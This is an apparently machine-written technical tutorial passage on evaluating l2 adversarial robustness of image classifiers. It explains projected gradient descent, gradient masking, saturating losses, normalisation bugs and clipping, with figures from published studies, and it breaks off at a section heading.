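# Telling real adversarial robustness from weak attacks under ℓ2-bounded perturbations

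## What an ℓ2 robustness claim says, and what a failed attack shows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had recognised the photograph now gives a different answer, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and it has proved hard to remove. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) could make Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

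Researchers have since built many classifiers that they hope will withstand such changes. They state this robustness as a number, for example that the model classifies 70% of test images correctly under any perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most 0.5. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Such a claim is hard to check, mainly because nobody can try every perturbation. Instead, the evaluator runs an attack, a program that searches for a harmful perturbation, and reports how often the search failed. It may have failed because no harmful perturbation exists within the bound or because the attack searched poorly.

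### Logits, loss and the input gradient

An image x is a list of d numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. Each number ranges from 0 (dark) to 1 (full intensity), so the valid images form the box [0,1]^d. The classifier computes one score per class, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class y minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is negative when the model errs. The softmax function, p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and people read these as probabilities.

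Most attacks work by pushing up a loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

The loss is close to zero when the model is right and confident, and it grows as the probability of the correct class falls. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the pixels to get the input gradient, a list of d numbers that measure how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. A small step along the gradient raises the loss more than any other step of the same Euclidean length, and after enough steps the model may give a wrong answer. But the gradient describes the loss only very close to the image, so it may not point towards the nearest mistake.

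### The ball, robust accuracy and the minimal perturbation

An ℓ2 claim at radius ε concerns every valid image within distance ε of the original:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}, \qquad \|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2}$$

A model is robust at x if it gives the correct class y for every x′ in this ball. Robust accuracy is the share of n test images for which that holds:

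$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x') = y_i \ \text{for every}\ x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i) \,\}$$

Here f(x′) is the class the model predicts for x′. At radius ε = 0, the formula gives ordinary accuracy. As ε grows, the value cannot rise, because the larger ball contains the smaller one.

One can also ask how far the nearest mistake lies. Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, set this second problem beside the first. In the first, the attacker maximises the loss inside a given ball. In the second, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

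$$r(x) = \min_{x' \in [0,1]^d} \|x'-x\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_{i \ne y} z_i(x') \ge z_y(x')$$

If a tie counts as an error, the model is robust at x exactly when r(x) > ε. Robust accuracy at ε is then the share of images whose r exceeds ε, so knowing r for every image would give the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. Liang and colleagues prefer r because a model that leads at one radius may trail at another, and accuracy at a single ε would not show this. That seems right, but using r does not remove the search problem, since an attack that finds an adversarial perturbation of length 1.2 shows only that r is at most 1.2.

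### What success and failure establish

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust at the image attacked. Anyone can verify the result by measuring the altered image's ℓ2 distance from the original, confirming that every pixel lies in [0,1], and running the model once. A failed attack is inconclusive, because its output is the same whether the ℓ2 ball contains no adversarial example or contains one that the attack missed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can.

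Defences have often seemed robust because the attacks used to test them were weak. Defensive distillation, a method in which one network learns from the softened outputs of another, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks, one of them for the ℓ2 norm, and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. Two years later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference and broke six completely and a seventh partially. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a fixed set of four attacks on 49 published models. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the difference was more than ten percentage points in 13 cases.

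Only six of those 49 models came with ℓ2 claims, and they fared better than most. For the five trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the reported figure at radius 0.5 was too high by 0.09 to 3.92 points. For the one trained on ImageNet, the reported figure at radius 3 was too high by 6.79 points.

So an attack can only bound robust accuracy from above. To bound it from below one needs a certificate, a proof that no adversarial example exists within the radius. The true value lies between the two. An invented example with 100 test images shows how the count works:

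| Result at radius ε | Images | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model errs before any change | 8 | not robust |
| Attack finds an adversarial example | 30 | not robust |
| Attack fails, and there is no proof | 22 | unknown |
| Certificate rules out every adversarial example | 40 | robust |

The attack fails on 62 of the 100 images, so robust accuracy is at most 62%. Certificates cover 40 of them, so it is at least 40%. Reporting a robust accuracy of 62% counts all 22 unknown images as robust. If a second attack then breaks nine of the 22, the upper bound drops to 53%, although the model has not changed. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it, so two mediocre attacks that break different images can together break more than a better one.

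Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give a real example of a falling upper bound. They attacked one network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, so no pixel could change by more than that. The network's accuracy was 95.6% after one gradient step, 93.2% after 40 steps, and 89.3% after 100 steps repeated from 20 random starting points.

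Sometimes the two bounds nearly meet. Croce and Hein tested another MNIST model, trained for certification, under the same limit. Their attacks gave an upper bound of 93.96%, and the proven lower bound was 93.32%. Such a small gap is unusual. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports only upper bounds, on the ground that lower bounds are often far below the true value, especially for models not trained for certification. The gap also tends to widen as ε grows. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found this for networks that label every pixel of an image, even when using the best of three attacks on each image. The certificates caused part of the widening, and attacks that were too weak may also have contributed.

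A failed attack is some evidence of robustness, and how much depends on the attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack reached. Obscurity cannot be negative, since no attack exceeds the true maximum. Nobody can compute it directly, but one can reason about it by asking whether the attack would have found an adversarial example if one existed. If it probably would not have, the reported accuracy depends more on the attack than on the model.

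### How large is a radius?

An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how many pixel values the perturbation can change. If each of d values changes by c, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is c√d, since the squares sum to dc². An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.3 can reach an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4.

The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is at least as large as its ℓ∞ norm and at most √d times as large, where d is the input dimension. For MNIST images, the set of perturbations with ℓ∞ norm up to 0.3 reaches an ℓ2 norm of 8.4 at its corners, but the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside it has a radius of only 0.3. A model that is robust at 0.3 in ℓ∞ is therefore guaranteed to be robust in ℓ2 only up to 0.3, and any claim beyond that needs separate evidence. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues seemed robust in ℓ2 even at 4.5.

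| Dataset | Values per image (d) | Customary ℓ2 radius | If spread evenly, change per value | Customary ℓ∞ limit | Largest ℓ2 norm under that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | about 2 | 18/255 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 8/255 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 3 | 2.0/255 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

Croce and Hein used these radii for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and RobustBench also uses 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The MNIST radius is more a habit than a standard, and RobustBench has no MNIST ranking that might settle it. An attacker can also concentrate the change in a few pixels. With a radius of 2 on MNIST, an attacker can turn four pixels from black to white and leave the other 780 unchanged.

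All these radii assume pixels between 0 and 1. Under this convention, which Carlini and Wagner state explicitly, switching one greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off is an ℓ2 change of 1.0, not 255. Other papers use different conventions. Uesato and colleagues write ε = 8 for what others call 8/255, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 would be 127.5 on their scale. Athalye and colleagues divide ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels, so their limits, such as 0.005, can't be compared directly with a 0.5 from another paper. A less obvious mistake is to measure distance after the network has standardised its inputs. Dividing pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25 makes every distance four times as long, so a nominal 0.5 allows a true change of only 0.125.

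Croce and colleagues say that researchers chose these radii so that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball. Liang and colleagues object that this reason would support other values just as well, and suspect that the choice is purely empirical. The choice does have an upper limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey. On MNIST this takes an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 × 28 = 14, and at that radius no classifier can be robust on more than one of the ten digits.

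### Why nobody computes the exact value

For a linear classifier, one can compute r(x). The boundary between the correct class and a rival is flat, and the distance to it is the difference between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If one ignores the box, r(x) is the smallest such distance over all rivals.

A typical network is linear only in patches. Its units pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off, and k units allow up to 2^k combinations, each with its own linear formula. The problem is easy within one patch, but a large network has too many patches to check one by one. Croce and colleagues note that exact robust accuracy is NP-hard to compute even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. Existing exact methods do not scale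 to large networks.

That leaves local search along the gradient, and the gradient can be misleading. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. According to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a gradient can be useless because it is too small or too noisy, or because it points in the wrong direction. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) stress in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that masking can stop an attack without shrinking the set of harmful perturbations.

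The simplest case involves softmax. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 doesn't change which logit is highest, so the model makes the same decisions and has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the probability of the chosen class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, the model's accuracy was 79.67% against an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% against their full set of attacks.

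Masking can be unintentional. Athalye and colleagues trace it in the defences they studied to operations without a usable derivative, randomness inside the model, and very long chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still calls masking one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective and later breaks.

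### Adversarial training

The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

For each training image, an attack searches for the point in the ball where the loss is highest (the inner maximum), and the training step then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss at that point (the outer minimum). *RobustBench* found variants of this method at the top of its rankings, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used defence. It has also held up well against later attacks. The original CIFAR-10 model had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04% under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and Croce and Hein could lower that only to 44.04%, while several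 defences proposed as successors lost 30 points or more. However, the method reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

The robustness a network gains from adversarial training depends on the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a single large gradient step instead of many small ones, it learned to resist that one step but had no robustness to the multi-step attack. An evaluator who tested it only with the single-step attack would have reported that the defense worked.

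## Running projected gradient descent inside an ℓ2 ball

The multi-step attack in that experiment was projected gradient descent (PGD), and most robustness evaluations begin with it. PGD increases the loss in small steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. A mistake in any of several details of the attack can make a fragile model look robust.

### The loop

The attacker has an image x with correct class y, a radius ε, a step size α and a number of steps T. The function "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

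1. Draw a random perturbation u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε and start from x⁰ = clip(x + u).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, g = ∇L(xᵗ, y).
3. Step a distance α along it, to w = xᵗ + α g/‖g‖₂.
4. If w lies further than ε from x, pull it back along the straight line towards x, to x + ε(w − x)/‖w − x‖₂.
5. Clip the result to [0,1]. This gives xᵗ⁺¹.
6. Run the model on xᵗ⁺¹, and save the image if its margin is the lowest so far.
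7. After T rounds of lines 2 to 6, restart from line 1 with a new u. Stop when the model errs or the restarts run out.

Each round requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, because line 2 of the next round reuses the forward pass from line 6.

A point u drawn uniformly from the ball has a random direction and length ε·r^{1/d}, where r is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, this length exceeds 0.999ε in about 95% of draws. A uniform start is therefore almost always close to the surface of the ball, so it makes sense to start one of the runs from the original image x.

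Without line 6, the attack returns the last point it reached. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries did this. When they repeated the original evaluations of two defences, they found that 23% of cases for one and 33% for the other had been counted as robust even though the search had passed through an adversarial example before ending on a correctly classified image.

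The attack should save the image with the lowest margin, even if the search maximizes a different loss. For example, the search might pass a point where the correct class has probability 0.49 and a rival has 0.51, so the model misclassifies the image with a cross-entropy of 0.71. Later the search might reach a point where the correct class has 0.30 and three rivals have 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The cross-entropy has risen to 1.20, but the model is right again. Code that keeps the point with the highest cross-entropy would discard the adversarial example.

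Restarts help because the loss has many separate peaks, and the starting point determines which one the search climbs. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, while using 20 starts of 40 steps each lowered it to 90.4%. But every restart computes the gradient in the same way, so restarts do little when the gradient is faulty.

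### Why the step has a fixed length

For a small enough step v, the loss changes by about g·v, the sum of the products of matching entries. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large this can be:

$$g \cdot v \;\le\; \|g\|_2\,\|v\|_2$$

The two sides are equal only if v points in the direction of g. The best step of length α is therefore αg/‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by about α‖g‖₂.

Many descriptions of PGD use the step α·sign(g) instead, which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount. This is the best step under an ℓ∞ limit, where changing one pixel doesn't restrict how much the others can change. Under an ℓ2 limit, it wastes length on pixels that barely affect the loss. A sign step scaled to length α achieves a fraction ‖g‖₁/(√d‖g‖₂) of the best possible gain, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. The fraction is about 0.80 if the entries of g follow a bell curve,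 and 0.10 if the gradient is spread evenly over 1% of the pixels and is zero elsewhere.

An unscaled sign step is even worse, because its ℓ2 length is α√d. On CIFAR-10, a nominal step of 0.1 therefore has length 5.5, eleven times the usual radius of 0.5. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the sign step in a formula meant for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, so anyone who implements an ℓ2 attack from such a formula should change the step.

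The other alternative is the raw step αg, as in textbook gradient ascent. Its length depends on the size of the gradient, which for cross-entropy varies enormously. Croce and Hein write the gradient as

$$\nabla L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

If only one rival class r has a noticeable probability, the cross-entropy gradient is approximately p_r(∇z_r − ∇z_y). At a margin m = z_y − z_r, p_r equals 1/(1 + e^m), or roughly e^{−m} when m is large. It is 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a margin of 20 and 0.5 at the decision boundary. Between those points, p_r scales up a raw gradient step by a factor of more than 200 million, so no single step size α suits both.

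Mądry and colleagues took steps of fixed length in their ℓ2 attacks because this made the step size easier to tune. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, normalised so that the attack would still make progress where the loss is nearly flat. In CleverHans' *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation*, a discussion thread about an attack library, users disagreed over whether code without normalisation was faulty. One user argued that the raw step is the correct form of projected gradient descent, and that normalisation can be undone by choosing a different step size for each image. Both points are fair mathematically, but the second would require a new step size for every image at every step, which amounts to normalising.

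The raw step's one advantage is that it shrinks with the gradient near a smooth peak inside the ball, so the search settles. Normalised steps keep overshooting the peak, but an attacker can make them settle too by reducing α during the run.

Leaving out the normalisation can ruin an evaluation. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defence that tries to detect adversarial inputs. Its robust accuracy on 100 images was 77% under 50 steps of PGD without normalisation, and 1% under 100 steps with it. Because they also changed the number of steps, the 76-point drop can't all be attributed to normalisation. But the 50-step attack without normalisation also failed on eight of ten test images when they removed the limit on the perturbation, and having too few steps seems unlikely to explain that.

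### Errors in the normalisation

Attack code usually stores the gradients for a batch of images in a single array, and a call that computes the norm of this array may return one number for the whole batch instead of one per image. Dividing by that number makes the steps too small. In a batch of 128 images whose gradients are equally long, each image moves α/√128, about 9% of the intended distance. When the lengths differ, the images that the model still classifies correctly move even less, because misclassified images have by far the largest cross-entropy gradients. An image with a gradient of length 0.001 moves at most a thousandth of α if it shares a batch with one of length 1. The evaluation then counts images as robust when the attack has hardly moved them. One can catch this error by attacking an image alone and then in a batch, from the same starting point. The two perturbations should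 be identical apart from rounding.

Averaging the loss over the batch, the default in common software, can also weaken the attack because it divides every image's gradient by the batch size N. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect on four ImageNet classifiers. Against InceptionV3, a 32-step ℓ2 attack at radius 0.5 succeeded on 94.54% of images when run on one image at a time and on 85.47% when run in batches of 128. Summing the loss instead of averaging it removed the drop.

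The result is puzzling at first because Redgrave and Crum's attack divides by the norm of the gradient, which should cancel the factor 1/N even if the code normalises over the whole batch. They blame vanishing gradients, which most likely affect the attack through numbers too small for the computer to represent and a constant in the denominator. They also found that attacks in 16-bit arithmetic, which represents small numbers less precisely, were weaker at every batch size.

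Programmers add such a constant to avoid dividing by zero. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a study of neural networks as models of the brain, includes a small η for this purpose in its ℓ2 attack. The step is then

$$\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2 + \eta} \qquad \text{with length} \qquad \alpha\,\frac{\|g\|_2}{\|g\|_2 + \eta}$$

The constant η does no harm while the gradient is much larger. In the brain study, the attack raises or lowers a model output directly, without a softmax to shrink its gradient. With cross-entropy, the gradient can easily be smaller than η. For example, if the margin is 20 and ∇z_r − ∇z_y has length 1, the cross-entropy gradient has length 2.06 × 10⁻⁹. With η = 10⁻⁸, the step is 2.06/(2.06 + 10), or 17%, of its intended length. If the code also averages the loss over 128 images, the step shrinks to 0.16%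 of its intended length.

It also matters whether the constant is inside the square root. Some code divides the gradient by √(‖g‖₂² + η) with η = 10⁻¹², so the denominator can't fall below 10⁻⁶. At a margin of 20, the step then keeps only 0.2% of its length.

It is better to normalize the gradient g without a stabilizing constant in the denominator. Dividing g by its largest absolute entry gives a vector whose norm is at least 1, so it is then safe to divide by that norm. Only a gradient of exact zeros needs separate treatment. The first division also prevents underflow. Computing a norm requires squaring the entries, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square of a number below about 3 × 10⁻²³ is zero. Without the first division, a gradient whose entries are all that small would have a computed norm of zero, even though its direction is still usable.

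### When the cross-entropy gradient is wrong

Normalising the gradient corrects the length of a step but cannot correct its direction, which for a confident model becomes inaccurate well before the gradient vanishes.

A 32-bit floating-point number carries about seven significant digits. At a margin of m = 20, the probability of the correct class is 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which the computer rounds to 1. The factor p_y − 1 in the gradient formula is then exactly zero, which removes the term that should push the correct logit down. The term that pushes the rival up remains nonzero because 32 bits can represent 2 × 10⁻⁹ itself. At a margin of about 100, e^{−m} falls below the smallest positive 32-bit number and the whole gradient becomes zero.

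| Margin | Length of the exact gradient | Share of the step left when η = 10⁻⁸ | Effect of 32-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | 100% | negligible |
| 15 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 97% | correct-class term wrong by up to a fifth |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 17% | correct-class term is zero |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | almost none | correct-class term is zero |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | none | entire gradient is zero |

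The table assumes two competing classes and a logit difference whose gradient has length 1.

How much the lost term matters depends on the model. If ∇z_r and ∇z_y are equally long and perpendicular, the computed direction is 45 degrees away from the true one. It can be further off if some change to the image, such as brightening it, raises all the logits together. This shared part cancels in the true gradient, since raising both logits equally doesn't bring the model closer to an error, but it remains in the computed gradient. Normalisation then scales the faulty gradient to full length. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic only postpones the problem, because the correct-class term still disappears at a margin of about 37 and the whole gradient at about 745.

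Ordinary training can also produce large margins. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found losses below 10⁻⁸ in ordinarily trained networks, on many of the images where an attack had failed. They attribute this to large weights, which inflate the margins and which plain training does nothing to limit. They then attacked the surviving images again with a loss that does not vanish. For a small CIFAR-10 network under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 6.26% to 0.10%. The effect was larger for single-step attacks, with accuracy falling from 19.78% to 3.36% for a 50-layer network on TinyImageNet. They gave the original attack extra random starts wherever it could use them, so the PGD result is not explained by the original attack having fewer tries. The gap narrowed when they trained a network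 with weight decay, which penalises large weights.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that the scale of a network's logits can change the robust accuracy measured with PGD. Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 defence, a ResNet-110 trained with a new loss function. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, using PGD on that new loss, and had noted that PGD on cross-entropy was a much weaker attack. Croce and Hein ran PGD on cross-entropy and measured a robust accuracy of 90.2%. After they divided all the logits by a million, which leaves every prediction unchanged, the same attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%.

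Step size mattered only after rescaling. On the original network, steps of ε/10 and ε/2 both left accuracy at 90.2%, as one would expect if the gradient is zero. On the rescaled network, the larger step lowered accuracy from 12.9% to 2.5%. Croce and Hein's own attack, which uses gradients of logit differences and has no step size, lowered it to 0.3% without rescaling. An evaluator who tuned only the step size would have seen 90.2% each time and perhaps taken the stability as a sign of robustness. The test used ℓ∞ perturbations, but the zero gradient comes from the loss, so it would also stop an ℓ2 attack.

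### Losses that do not saturate

The simplest remedy is to climb the negative of the margin:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

The gradient of the logit-difference loss is ∇z_r − ∇z_y, where r is the strongest rival class. It contains no exponentials, so high confidence does not shrink it. The attack needs the logits, so if a model ends in a softmax layer, the attack must use the values from before that layer. For defensive distillation, Pintor and colleagues found a robust accuracy of 95% with the original attack and 1% after changing the attack to use the logits.

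The margin loss still changes with the scale of the logits. Normalised steps make this harmless in most cases, but a constant in the denominator would bring the problem back for a model with tiny logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 20, 0 and −5 and the first class correct, the margin loss is −20 and the DLR loss is −20/25 = −0.8. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 changes the margin loss to −20,000 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.8. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the DLR loss unchanged. The formula needs at least three classes.

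Croce and Hein compared the margin and DLR losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Attacks using the margin loss left up to 21 points more accuracy on a single model than attacks using DLR, and never more than 5 points less. DLR can also fail. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence whose scores all become nearly equal for unusual inputs, which makes DLR's denominator extremely small. An attack with DLR left 20% robust accuracy, while the same attack with cross-entropy left 2%. On the detection defence that had seemed 77% robust, DLR left 68% and cross-entropy 3%.

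A third remedy keeps cross-entropy but shrinks the logits first. Dividing them by a fixed number works if the number is well chosen. A divisor that is too small leaves the gradient saturated, while one that is too large makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so the gradient pushes up every rival class with the same weight instead of concentrating on the closest. Yu and colleagues discuss MIFPE, which avoids the choice by dividing the logits by the current gap between the two largest, so that the gap becomes 1 for every image at every step. The code treats the divisor as a constant when it differentiates.

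The T-MIFPE refinement sets the gap to a value t that minimises the relative rounding error. Its derivation bounds the absolute error by a constant that depends on the number format, so the relative error is smallest where the gradient is largest. With two classes, the size of the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + e^t), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28. At t = 1 the gradient is within 4% of that peak, so the refinement can improve little on t = 1.

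Lee and Chandrakasan preferred to keep cross-entropy but target the second most likely class, so that the attack lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. When the model is sure of the correct class y, the loss for any other class r is large, and its gradient is close to the full difference ∇z_y − ∇z_r. To lower this loss, the attack steps in the opposite direction, along ∇z_r − ∇z_y. In their tests on ordinary networks, this generally worked better than dividing the logits by a constant.

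For models trained to be robust in ℓ2, the choice of loss usually makes little difference. Croce and Hein call the difference marginal, and the figures are consistent with this in Yu and colleagues, who ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on five CIFAR-10 models at radius 0.5. The last column gives the lowest recorded accuracy for each model, from a set of attacks that takes at least 4,900 steps.

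| Accuracy before attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Long set of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.74% | 81.71% | 80.93% | 80.94% | 80.57% | 80.53% |
| 90.90% | 75.20% | 74.89% | 74.95% | 74.56% | 74.50% |
| 88.51% | 74.77% | 73.88% | 73.89% | 73.67% | 73.66% |
| 89.05% | 66.56% | 67.00% | 67.02% | 66.50% | 66.44% |
| 88.02% | 66.22% | 66.58% | 66.60% | 66.16% | 66.09% |

Cross-entropy leaves robust accuracy at most 1.2 points above the last column, and on two models it beats both the margin loss and DLR. T-MIFPE improved on MIFPE by at most 0.01 points. A second loss is worth running because cross-entropy fails completely on an occasional model. In the same experiments, the ℓ∞ model appeared to have 79% robust accuracy under cross-entropy, but had only 40.07% under the margin loss and 45.10% under DLR.

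In these experiments, GAMA-PGD, a variant of PGD with its own loss, came close to the lowest known accuracy on most of the ℓ∞ models. When carried over to the five ℓ2 models, it left accuracy between 4.6 and 8.1 points higher than PGD with plain cross-entropy loss did. Strong results under one norm therefore don't establish that an attack, or its settings, will work under another.

### Staying inside the box

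Line 4 of the loop keeps the image in the ball, and line 5 clips it to the box [0,1]^d. Clipping can't push the image back out of the ball, because every original pixel is already between 0 and 1, so clipping never moves a pixel farther from its original value.

But the attack may have used less than the full radius after clipping to the valid pixel range. If every pixel is 0, as on a black background, and a perturbation of length ε has random signs, clipping removes its negative components. This leaves about half the squared length, so the norm falls to √0.5 ε, or about 0.71ε. On MNIST, where most of the image is black, an attack with a nominal radius of 2 may be searching within a considerably smaller one.

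Swapping the two lines is an easy improvement. If one clips first and then shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε, the result is still in the box, because it lies on the line segment between the original image and the clipped one, both of which are too. The attack still uses the full radius whenever the clipped perturbation is at least ε long.

This is not quite the nearest allowed point, which is what "projection" strictly means. To find the nearest point, one minimises ‖z − w‖² over all z in the box with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε. Attaching a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the distance limit separates the problem into one small problem per pixel, namely to minimise (z_i − w_i)² + λ(z_i − x_i)² between 0 and 1. Each has the solution clip((w_i + λx_i)/(1 + λ)). Writing s for 1/(1 + λ) gives

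$$P(w) = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + s\,(w - x)\big), \qquad 0 < s \le 1$$

If clip(w) is inside the ball, s is 1. Otherwise s is the value at which the clipped perturbation has length exactly ε. This length never falls as s grows, so we can find s by bisection. Bisection starts with the interval from 0 to 1, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains s. Thirty halvings determine s to about nine decimal places and take negligible compute compared with a pass through the network.

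An example with two pixels shows the difference. Let x = (0.9, 0.5), ε = 0.5 and w = (1.5, 1.1).

| Method | Perturbation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink, then clip | (0.100, 0.354) | 0.367 |
| Clip, then shrink | (0.098, 0.490) | 0.500 |
| Exact projection, s = 0.816 | (0.100, 0.490) | 0.500 |

The first method leaves more than a quarter of the radius unused. The other two differ very little here, and clipping first is probably good enough for most attacks.

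Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, show how to find the scaling factor s without bisection. Suppose pixel i changes by δ_i and can move a distance c_i in that direction before it reaches 0 or 1. After scaling by s and clipping, it adds min(s²δ_i², c_i²) to the perturbation's squared length. The total is piecewise linear in s², with a bend wherever a pixel reaches its limit, so sorting the bends and adding up the segments gives the exact s. Their method also allows s above 1, which stretches a perturbation that clipping has made too short, but a projection has to cap s at 1. There is no solution if the perturbation stays shorter than ε even with every changed pixel at its limit, and the code should check for that case.

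Part of the step itself can also be wasted. If a pixel is already black and the gradient would make it darker, that entry uses up part of α and clipping then cancels the change. Setting such entries to zero before normalising gives the whole step to pixels that can change. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) goes further by treating the classifier as linear around the current image and computing the smallest perturbation that changes the answer while staying inside the box. Earlier attacks had ignored the box and clipped afterwards. The ℓ2 version of *Square Attack* (2019), which uses no gradients, adds the length lost to clipping to its next change.

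Clipping also causes a problem for attacks with momentum, which add part of the previous step to the next one. Carlini and Wagner point out that clipping moves the image without updating the optimiser's record of past steps, so the record no longer matches the image's position. They considered clipping inside the loss instead, but then a pixel can drift far beyond the limit, where the loss is flat and no gradient brings it back. A change of variables avoids both problems. The attack represents each pixel as ½(tanh(ω) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any ω, and searches over ω without limits. The derivative of this expression approaches zero for pixels near pure black or white, so an attack on MNIST has to start with the black background slightly grey.

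## Choosing the step size and the number of steps

An evaluator running PGD has to choose the step size α and the number of steps T. Papers usually give α as a fraction of the radius ε. *DRIFT* (2025) uses 40 steps of ε/10 in its ℓ2 attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of ε/4 in its ℓ∞ attack, and chooses that step size because it is common practice. There are better reasons than common practice for choosing a fraction, but they don't all favor the same value.

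### Three rules for a fixed step

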